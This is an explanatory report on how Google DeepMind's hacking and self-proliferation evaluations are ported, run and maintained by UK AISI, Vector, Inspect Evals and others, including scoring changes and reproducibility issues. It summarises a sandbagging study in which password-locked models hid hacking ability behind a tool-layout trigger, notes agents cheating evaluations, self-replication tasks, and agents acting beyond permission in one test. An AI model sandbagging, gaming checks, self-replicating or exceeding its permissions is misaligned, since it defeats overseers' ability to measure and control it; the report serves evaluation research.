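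To separate the effect of the model from that of the agent, a tester would need to run the old model with the new agent, or a new model with the old agent. Outsiders cannot run the first test because Google has retired the Gemini 1.0 models, which also kept the maintainers from reproducing the original result. They cannot run the second because Google DeepMind never published its agent. Google DeepMind might still be able to run both if it has kept the model and the code.

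Open models avoid this problem because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. If a developer publishes an open model's score with a new evaluation, people who port the evaluation can run the same model years later and compare the results. Google has published a score for the open model Gemma 2 27B on its in-house suite. But the model solved only one of the 13 challenges, so a port could be much harder than the original and still give nearly the same score. The two open models in the governments' joint exercise would be more useful for checking InterCode, since both solved more than half of the tasks on average. However, Seah and colleagues call them only Model E and Model F, so other testers don't know which models to run.

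## Which government institutes and other evaluators have used the tasks?

The best-documented outside test using Google DeepMind's own hacking challenges is an April 2025 study of 11 models by the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Government institutes have published results on InterCode-CTF, which Google DeepMind used but did not write. UK AISI relies mainly on its own tests to assess new models.

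An organisation can reuse an evaluation in four ways. It can host a port for others to run, run the tasks itself, adapt them to a new research question, or build a successor, which is a new test that develops ideas from the old one. Hosting reveals the least about who uses the tasks. The documentation of the ports sits under a UK government account on GitHub, but the repository's more than 200 evaluations come from the community, as Arcadia Impact explains. A port's presence there shows only that somebody wrote it and the maintainers accepted it, not that UK AISI runs it on new models before release.

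A report naming Google DeepMind's tasks would be better evidence that UK AISI uses them, but the institute withholds many details. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. UK AISI could therefore be using some of the tasks privately, but the ports are not evidence that it is.

### The Vector Institute's run

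The Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard* lists two hacking benchmarks, InterCode-CTF and In-House-CTF. In-House-CTF is the port of the 13 challenges that Inspect Evals attributes to Google DeepMind's 2024 paper. Vector ran both benchmarks through Inspect Evals with the ReAct agent. The leaderboard lists no self-proliferation or self-reasoning tasks.

The Vector Institute also claims to have worked with Google DeepMind to open-source and "independently validate" the company's dangerous-capability benchmarks. It does not explain what the validation involved. Vector may have compared the port's results with Google DeepMind's, or it may only have run the tasks on several models. Because Vector helped create Inspect Evals and worked with the company on the release, its run is good evidence that the port works but weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same using only the public files.

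Vector's article doesn't discuss the hacking scores separately. Across all the agent benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every model did poorly on SWE-bench Verified's programming problems, and Vector concluded that such specialised work needs a more specialised scaffold than a general agent with tools. The same could be true of hacking, so Vector's CTF scores may understate the models' abilities.

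The leaderboard is more useful than the article because Vector provides the log of every run. The CTF port's documentation has no scores, so a new user can check a first run against Vector's logs instead. One of the 11 models was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google reported in 2024 had solved 4 of the 13 challenges. Vector's logs therefore allow a nearly direct comparison between the port and the original. Outsiders can no longer make that comparison with the Gemini 1.0 models because they have been retired.

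This comparison requires counting the challenges that Gemini solved at least once, and checking how many attempts Vector made and whether it turned the password hints on. Google may also have updated Gemini 1.5 Pro between the two tests.

The other published runs are smaller. The contributors to the self-reasoning port tested three models, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran InterCode in February 2026. Dreadnode built a version of the CTF suite for its own platform rather than Inspect, but has shown only a few example runs.

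### The governments' joint exercise

UK AISI led the hacking part of the joint exercise whose InterCode results appeared above. The participants belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes and offices. This was their third exercise, after those in November 2024 and February 2025. UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them.

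*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes testing with two public benchmarks: InterCode, with 79 tasks, and Cybench, with 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, provided the implementation of Cybench and its agents.

The exercise is therefore only indirect evidence that governments reuse Google DeepMind's work. The institutes ran a benchmark that Google DeepMind had also used, and they credit it to John Yang's group. They worked in Inspect, but the Inspect Evals port has 78 tasks, so they either changed the port or used another version. The American contribution was a different hacking evaluation, which a US body had built and shared. The exercise doesn't show whether these institutes use Google DeepMind's own challenges in private.

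The main purpose of the exercise was to find out which decisions by the tester affect the results. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt, the two open models had these average success rates:

| Benchmark | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 79 tasks | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Cybench, 40 tasks | 10.5% | 8.2% |

InterCode and Cybench both consist of CTF challenges, but a government that tested Model E only on InterCode might conclude that it was a competent hacker, while one that used only Cybench might conclude the opposite. The fact that a test uses CTF challenges is therefore little guide to its difficulty.

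The testers made ten attempts per task, more than they needed for a reliable average, because the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The CTF port also makes ten attempts by default, so a tester who only wants the mean might need just five, although a suite of 13 challenges gives noisier results than one of 79.

The testers also removed either the command-line tools or the Python tool but left both listed in the prompt. Average scores fell slightly. The agents usually worked around the missing tool, for example by starting Python from the command line, but used many more tokens.

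The two models failed in different ways. Model F often called a tool for giving up long before it reached the token limit. Model E continued for longer but got stuck, restating nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps in 55% of its attempts, compared with under 4% for Model F. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show this difference, which matters for elicitation because a message telling the agent to continue might help Model F, but Model E would probably need help to try something new.

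UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the models ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. UK AISI recommends checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of such faults.

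The two accounts disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures significantly lowered Model E's success rate and hardly affected Model F's. UK AISI reports that Model F's success rate fell significantly and Model E's hardly changed. The longer account is probably right, because two separate analyses in it agree and it attributes Model F's result to other settings that limited the variety of its output.

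Singapore led the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and used a different testing tool, Moonshot. The tasks came from seven public datasets and a new set from Kenya. They mostly tested whether an agent would refuse a harmful request or ignore malicious instructions hidden in a file. Google DeepMind's tasks would have been a poor fit because they test whether a model can do something harmful, rather than whether it agrees to.

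### A study of models that hide their abilities

UK AISI used InterCode for a different purpose in a study of sandbagging, published in December 2025 with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examines whether testers can tell a weak model from a strong one that is hiding its ability. Ten of the paper's 13 authors worked at UK AISI.

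In a game between two teams, the red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. The blue team had to identify those two models and the tests on which they underperformed. The game used five evaluations, including InterCode.

The red team made the two sandbagging models by password-locking, or training a model to do badly unless its input contains a certain trigger. Both started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and learned to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so their mistakes resembled those of a genuinely weak model. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on CTF-style tasks. Oak's trigger was a small change in the layout of the list of available tools, so the layout that testers normally use kept its ability hidden.

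Password-locking let the researchers measure a model's hidden ability, which testers can never do with an ordinary model. A model counted as sandbagging only if, on at least one evaluation, it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger than without it and the difference was statistically significant.

The red team chose InterCode partly because its tasks are hard enough that failures look natural. An agent can also fail a hacking task without stating anything false. The red team expected this to weaken deception probes, which look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity.

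In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change the prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It suspected Oak of sandbagging on InterCode after better prompts raised the score by 8 percentage points. It also considered all three honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

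The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and one other model as honest, but its suspicion of Oak fell below the level needed for a correct answer, so it classified two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train any model on a correct InterCode solution, which later analysis suggested would have exposed Oak. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

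Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to underperform may differ from models that underperform strategically on their own. Their models had learned to fail without reasoning about it, so their written reasoning could not reveal a plan. Google DeepMind's check of Gemini 3 Pro looked for such reasoning, so it could still be useful despite the blue team's failure. But that failure does show that a developer who wanted to deceive outside testers could probably do so if the testers could only read transcripts and change prompts.

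The team probably used the Inspect port. As in the port, it ran 78 of the 100 tasks, leaving out 22 that need the internet, and gave the agent two tools, Bash and Python. The team cites Yang's original benchmark for the tasks.

The researchers adapted the evaluation, since they no longer used the score to measure danger. They compared the same model with and without its trigger, so the difference between the scores mattered more than the total. A public benchmark that had become too easy for the newest models was still useful for this comparison.

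### Why UK AISI wrote its own hacking challenges

UK AISI already had private hacking challenges by May 2024, two months after Google DeepMind's paper. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) describes tests of five publicly available models on three sets of CTF challenges:

| Source | Intended for | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, public | High-school students | 83 |
| CSAW, public | University students | 12 |
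| UK AISI, private | Testing AI models | 10 |

The best models solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges, but the university-level challenges were much harder for them. Each model had three attempts and needed one success. Google DeepMind uses the same rule but allows more attempts, so this version is harder to pass.

The private challenges were a check on contamination, since the institute had never published their solutions. The models did about as well on the private set, so the institute thought leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. But a moderate benefit from memorised solutions would be hard to detect with only ten challenges. If a model solves five, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 24% to 76%.

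Agents with internet access can also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. Keeping a challenge private protects against both this and memorisation.

The institute had reasons besides contamination for writing its own challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, recalls that the institute commissioned its first custom challenges before it began adapting public ones. It believed it understood the risks it wanted to measure better than people who design hacking competitions did. It also often had only a short time with a model before release, which favoured tests that a computer could grade.

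One advantage of public challenges, though, is that many people have already attempted them, and their results show how hard each one is for humans. UK AISI had to recruit people to provide that comparison for its custom challenges.

Automatic scores are also only part of the institute's testing. In what Ghanem calls agent-based probing, a specialist watches an agent work on a CTF challenge and gives it hints between steps. This resembles the expert help in Google DeepMind's abandoned best-of-N method, but Ghanem treats the result as a qualitative sign of how close the agent is to succeeding. Because the result doesn't have to be a probability, probing doesn't need the formula that made best-of-N so inaccurate.

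### From CTF challenges to cyber ranges

By February 2025 UK AISI was putting most of its effort in this area into cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defence. Ghanem's objections to CTF challenges concern realism, complexity and the absence of defenders:

| Feature | Typical CTF challenge | The ranges UK AISI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | A few Linux containers | Virtual machines with several operating systems |
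| Network | Every machine can reach every other | Firewalls separate parts of the network |
| Exploration | Little searching and few false leads | Much searching, with many possible dead ends |
| Goal | Find a hidden string | Cause an effect, such as getting data out of the network |
| Defenders | Nobody is watching | Monitoring software may detect the agent |

He was talking about CTF challenges in general, but much of this applies to Google DeepMind's suite too.

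Monitoring is probably the most important addition. Ghanem would first want to check whether agents can avoid it. Defenders can also learn what an AI attack looks like from recordings of agents in a range.

UK AISI built its ranges from scratch rather than adding monitors and false leads to existing challenges. Inspect's ready-made sandboxes suited small networks of containers, but for the ranges the institute ran many virtual machines on its own powerful servers, which gave it control over the operating systems and the network layout. It had looked at existing ranges, but many of them trained people in a single weakness or tested older kinds of AI. Ghanem suspects good ones are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

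The ranges are still simpler than a real attack. At the time of the talk, they started with the attacker already inside the network, so they did not test whether a model could trick an employee into revealing a password. They also still used flags. One range has nine, each marking progress through a longer attack. UK AISI reported that, up to October 2025, models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three flags, but their success rates on the other two remained low.

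Models improved faster on the institute's other hacking tasks. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks it rated apprentice level, which require less than a year of human experience. By October 2025, the best models completed 50%. In 2025, the institute tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

Better elicitation also raised these scores. Two weeks of work on one agent's prompts, tools and structure raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic agent to reach a 25% success rate. UK AISI warns that its results may still underestimate what models can do.

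UK AISI has shared more of its software than of its high-risk tasks. Its *Inspect Cyber* introduces an open framework for building hacking evaluations that saves teams from rewriting the same setup code for every new benchmark. Other testers can use it to build similar evaluations while the institute's own tasks stay out of training data.

### RepliBench and other tests of self-replication

UK AISI built RepliBench to test self-replication. Its 20 evaluations include simplified versions of tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The port of Google DeepMind's self-proliferation suite has ten tasks.

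Both suites include acquiring resources and setting up models, but this overlap doesn't show that RepliBench was based on Google DeepMind's tasks. METR had published tasks based on a similar threat model in 2023, and anyone who breaks self-replication into steps will arrive at some of the same ones. UK AISI had also used other sources for its autonomy tasks in May 2024, when it took them from METR and the public benchmark GAIA and added two of its own. RepliBench also tests the ability to keep access to a computer after copying a model to it, which none of the ten ported tasks is designed to test.

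UK AISI reports results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves to new machines and staying there.

An average of 60% does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of replicating. Suppose that replication takes four independent steps and that a model succeeds 90% of the time at the first two and 30% at the last two. Its average is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is

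0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07.

The chance of success in the real world would probably be lower still, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would also have to avoid detection. UK AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely at the time and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

Academic groups have also written their own tests. The Fudan group in China discussed Google DeepMind's tasks at length but built a new task. *SOCK*, a US paper by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), presents five tasks in which an agent has to copy itself, keep a process running, or move a copy to a neighbouring container. It cites Google DeepMind's 2024 paper throughout as background but does not claim to have adapted that paper's tasks.

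SOCK criticises earlier experiments, including Google DeepMind's, because they often ignored whether a copy could persist, paid too little attention to the cost of computing power, and were hard for others to standardise. The last criticism is only partly fair to Google DeepMind, which published task files but no agent. SOCK leaves out acquiring money and computing power because they are difficult to simulate, so it covers less here than the tasks it criticises.

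Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts at the SOCK tasks, or 65%. This figure cannot be compared with the best RepliBench results, although they look similar, because the tasks are so different. SOCK's overall score is also hard to interpret as a measure of danger, because models score higher if they are faster and use fewer resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but received the lowest score of the eight models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for the highest. Raizada and colleagues do not explain why two pairs of models have identical scores to two decimal places, which is surprising for a score that depends on running time.

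SOCK's developers believe it is the first formal benchmark for self-replication in language models. UK AISI had already published RepliBench results from the second quarter of 2025, before the release of GPT-5, one of the models in the SOCK study. RepliBench does not appear in SOCK's reference list.

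## Who keeps shared evaluations working, and what goes wrong?

A small nonprofit now maintains the ports, and Google DeepMind has no documented role in the work. Between February and May 2026, the maintainers made four changes to the CTF port that could raise or lower a model's score. One corrected a mistake that the previous change had probably introduced. An organisation that uses the ports avoids a lot of programming but also takes on mistakes like these.

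### Who does the work

Volunteers have written many of the evaluations in Inspect Evals. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week programmes in which one project manager supervised five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan for a port, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it before programming began.

Contributors then ran strong models on the port and investigated any score that differed from the original by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the temperature setting. To limit costs, contributors often tested models on only 10–20% of the data or spent at most $100.

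This check works for a large set of questions but barely works for Google DeepMind's 13 challenges, because one extra solved challenge moves the score by 7.7 percentage points. A port would pass only if it solved exactly as many challenges as the original.

UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for coordinating the volunteers. The sums were small. Arcadia Impact, which had managed the repository under contract to UK AISI since January 2025, valued its work up to about September of that year at roughly £110,000. It had asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff instead of 1.5, but because of budget limits and a new tax requirement, it got £53,000 for the next three months, enough for 1.2 full-time staff.

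Arcadia Impact calculated that this would cover at most two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and contributions promptly, so it asked for $50,000 on Manifund and received it. Two of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over in the long run.

In September 2025, six people at UK AISI and two at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave the maintainers detailed feedback. Users did not trust the ports enough to skip their own checks, so they were again duplicating some of the work that the repository was meant to save. Some faults were obvious because they crashed an evaluation, but others went unnoticed, such as badly configured tools or agents that got a high score by cheating. Updates to third-party software could also break an evaluation or change how it worked.

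UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the download page for the November release, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer instead of Arcadia Impact, as did Inspect Evals in September. Jay had mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia Impact still held the contract, so Generality Labs may have grown out of the same team. Neither release page explains the connection or mentions a current contract with UK AISI, so it is unclear who pays for the work now.

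Inspect Evals' maintainers have also stopped accepting code for new evaluations, according to the project's *Technical Contribution Guide*. Developers instead keep the code themselves and add an entry to a public register. Only approved contributors can now submit corrections to existing evaluations, but anyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it.

These rules should reduce the maintainers' workload, but they shift more of the quality control to each evaluation's developers. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a new evaluation to come with a report on whether it measured what it claimed to, and an analysis of transcripts from each model tested. The maintainers no longer enforce its code standards. They remain responsible for the older ports, including Google DeepMind's.

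Google DeepMind released new self-reasoning tasks in 2025 and still runs that suite on its own models, but no maintenance work or money from the company is mentioned in the ports' changelogs or Arcadia Impact's funding proposal. In December 2025 the company signed a new research agreement with UK AISI, which announced a wider collaboration and did not mention the ports.

Even the container images for the CTF port may depend on one person. The documentation's example uses an image from "marshw", which looks like a personal account and may belong to Marshall Wang, who probably contributed to the self-proliferation port. If the account closed, users would have to build the machines themselves from the public files.

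### Four changes to the CTF port

An older copy of the CTF port's page in Inspect Evals has no version number or changelog. The current changelog begins on 29 January 2026, so nobody can use it to date earlier mistakes. The longest possible durations in this table assume that a behaviour dates from the repository's launch in November 2024.

| Date in 2026 | New version | Change | Likely effect on scores | How long the old behaviour lasted |
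|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 2.1.0 | An unreadable flag counts as a failure instead of stopping the run | Lower | Unknown, up to 15 months |
| 21 April | 4-A | A new default agent reminds the model to submit | Higher or lower | Unknown, up to 17 months |
| 1 May | 5-A | The limit of 50 applies to messages, not submissions | Lower | Probably 10 days |
| 5 May | 6-A | One challenge asks for a password, not its hash | Higher | Unknown, up to 18 months |

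The February change concerns the scorer, which reads the correct flag from the sandbox after each attempt. The scorer used to stop with an error if it could not read the flag, so a fault near the end could interrupt an evaluation of 130 runs. According to Inspect Evals, it now marks the attempt as failed, with an explanation, and continues, but this means a model that found the flag gets no credit if the scorer cannot read it.

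Suppose a model succeeds in every attempt at 13 challenges, but the scorer can never read the flag for one of them. The model then scores 12/13, or 92%, instead of 100%. Occasional faults do less harm under Google DeepMind's rule, which requires only one success in ten attempts, because the model has other chances. Both kinds of fault can only make the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Testers should search the logs for these faults and repeat the affected attempts.

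The April change replaced an agent that could keep repeating a request until it ran out of messages when a provider's content filter blocked the model's output. Fixing this saves money but probably changes few results, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. The new reminder to submit is more likely to affect scores. It may cause early, wrong submissions, but it helps when a model has found the flag and not submitted it.

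With the new agent, the port mistakenly used the number meant to limit messages to limit submissions instead. A model could therefore submit 50 answers instead of one, and the port's usual limit of 50 messages did not apply.

Both effects could raise scores, though the missing message limit probably mattered more. Extra submissions mainly help a model that has miscopied the flag or submitted the wrong string. Without the limit, any model could use far more than the usual two dozen commands. A model that needed 60 messages to find a flag could pass in version 4-A and fail in 5-A.

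The mistake probably dates from 21 April, when the agent it affected became the default. A similar error in Inspect Evals' port of the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, an unrelated set of hacking challenges, supports this date. That port had also used a limit on turns as a limit on submissions, and its changelog lists the same change of agent on 21 April and a correction on 1 May. The InterCode port changed agents on the same day, but its changelog lists no such correction. Its separate settings for messages and submissions may have prevented the error.

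Abbas and colleagues had warned in 2025 that errors in a central repository could spread through the research community. Here the same kind of error affected two hacking benchmarks, so a tester who ran both to check one against the other could have got inflated scores on both.

The mistake also hid a possible drawback of the new reminder, which is that it may lead models to submit too early. While the mistake lasted, a model that did so could try again. Since 1 May, a wrong submission has ended the run.

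The last correction changed the wording of a database challenge. The original instruction was to find the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer normally stores a password, but the flag was the password itself. A model could therefore fail by following the instruction exactly or pass by ignoring it. The correction can add at most one challenge to the number solved, or 7.7 percentage points to the mean accuracy.

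Somebody reported this error in the project's public issue list, but the changelog doesn't include the person's name or any source for the other three changes. The contributors may have introduced the wording, or it may have come from Google DeepMind's task description, in which case the company's own results could have the same flaw. If the error was there from the start, it also affected the Vector Institute's run in April 2025. Automatic tests would probably have missed it because the code worked as intended, but a person reading the transcripts could have noticed a model submitting a hash.

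The documentation includes no scores from before and after these changes, so the size of each effect is unknown. Testing one open model on every version would measure these effects and require few resources, since the suite has only 13 challenges.

### Making a score reproducible

The maintainers now give each evaluation a version number and letter, such as 5-A. As Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains, the number goes up when a change, such as a new prompt, dataset or scoring rule, could make results no longer comparable with earlier ones. The letter changes when users have to run the evaluation differently, for example because a setting has a new name. A score from 5-A can be compared with one from 5-B, but perhaps not with one from 6-A.

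Version numbers from before this scheme are less reliable. When the scorer changed in February, the CTF port went only from 2.0.0 to 2.1.0, although a scoring change would now require a new main number. Eleven days later, the port went from 2.1.0 to 3-A only because the maintainers adopted the new scheme.

The software package that contains all the evaluations has its own version number, which is easy to confuse with these. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats a correction to an evaluation or scorer as a patch, the smallest kind of package update, so an update that looks trivial can change a model's score. The package is also updated often, going from 0.22.0 to 0.30.0 in the 59 days up to 23 November 2026.

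Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to illustrate the problem. A tester runs GPT-4o, updates the package and then runs GPT-5. The update has raised the time limit to six minutes, so GPT-5 may score higher because it had more time. The tester can either run GPT-4o again on the new version or install the old version to test GPT-5.

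Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* reports that GPT-4o scored well enough for a medal in 32% of the MLE-bench competitions on the new version and 18% on the old one. The maintainers attribute the difference to the time limit, but the standard errors are about 10 and 8 percentage points, so it could also be chance.

Both solutions are hard to apply to Google DeepMind's suite. Outsiders can't rerun the retired Gemini 1.0 models, and installing an old version of the port brings back its mistakes, including the wrongly worded database challenge.

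An evaluation can also change when the material it downloads changes. On 9 February 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals pinned the InterCode port's dataset to one saved state of the original group's repository, so later edits there no longer affect the test. The CTF port downloads container images instead, and the documentation's example names an image without a version. Whoever controls the account hosting that image could replace it without changing the port's version number.

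The InterCode port's evaluation report is a good model for publishing a result. It includes the task version, the exact command, the number of attempts and the reason Gemini's result is missing. For the CTF port, the easiest way to give this information is to publish the log, which already contains the versions of the task and the software. A tester who cannot do that should report at least:

- the task version, and the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals
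- the exact name of the model and settings such as temperature
- the agent, and whether the password hints were on
- the limits on messages and submissions
- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them
- the digest of each container image, a fingerprint that changes if the image does

It also helps to record why each attempt ended, as Inspect Evals recommends. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a model gave a wrong answer or ran out of messages.

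Repeating the test also takes a fairly powerful computer. The maintainers recommend 100 gigabytes of free disk space for running everything in the repository, including 65 for evaluations that use containers. Most evaluations need only half a gigabyte of memory, but some of Google DeepMind's need up to 32 gigabytes, more than many laptops have.

### Depending on a shared framework

Apollo Research considered the drawbacks of depending on other people's software before it gave up its own framework in 2024. It expected to have less control over basic design decisions, such as whether to prioritize type safety, which catches certain programming errors before a program runs. Type safety was a priority in Apollo's framework but not in Inspect. Apollo also expected a general framework to be more complicated than one built for its own needs, and new features to take longer because it would have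 to persuade someone else to add them. Moving its existing evaluations could take weeks and introduce new bugs, so it wanted to switch only if there was a clear benefit.

Apollo Research switched to Inspect anyway, partly because in earlier collaborations it had to rewrite its evaluations for whatever framework its partners used. The three-month trial also eased its worry about waiting for new features. Inspect's developers often answered complicated questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. That is a good reason to trust the team, but the benefit depends on the team staying responsive.

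The UK AI Security Institute cites Apollo Research's decision to use Inspect in its announcement of the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the institute's methods and infrastructure published on 18 June 2026. The institute says Apollo chose Inspect for features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes. In 2024, Apollo said it expected Inspect to add these features later.

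The playbook deals with the work that remains after a team has installed Inspect. It divides the infrastructure into five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The testing framework, Inspect |
| Isolate | Sandboxes suited to the risk of each test |
| Connect | Control over the cost of calls to AI companies' models, and records of those calls |
| Run | The computers, data and tools that researchers work with |
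| Scale | Enough computing power to host the largest open models |

A port of Google DeepMind's tasks runs in the first layer and relies on the second. An organisation that tests many models before release also needs much of the rest, which UK AISI says most teams build from scratch and rarely document. UK AISI has published only some of its own code, so other institutes still have to build some parts themselves. METR has already built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running evaluations in the cloud.

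Inspect itself has grown from more than 50 contributors in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute, to more than 240 by June 2026. Version 0.3.224 came out on 20 May (UK AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026) and version 0.3.287 on 31 October, which is a new version every two or three days. Apollo Research had worried about slow development, but the problem for users now is keeping up with the releases.

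UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases between 6 and 31 October, four of them with changes that can break existing code. One release also changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and the developers warned that this might shift scores. An evaluation's own version number might not reflect such a change, because the evaluation's code stays the same.

Several of the October changes protect the computer that runs the test from the agent being tested. For example, sandboxes can no longer write to folders on that computer by default. Earlier in the year, UK AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests acted against real people and organisations without permission. On 1 October it described security changes to its own evaluations and the work still to be done.

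A security improvement can also affect scores. Since version 0.3.286, Inspect has read files from a container with the permissions of the container's ordinary user, unless the evaluation's code requests administrator permissions. If the CTF scorer uses this function without requesting them, it can no longer read a flag that only an administrator may see. Since February, the port has counted an unreadable flag as the model's failure. The documentation does not explain how the scorer reads the flag, so the change may not affect the port. But the November release of Inspect Evals accepts any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards, so two testers with the same version of the port could be using versions of Inspect that handle permissions differently. They can check for the problem by searching their logs for the scorer's explanation that it could not read the flag.
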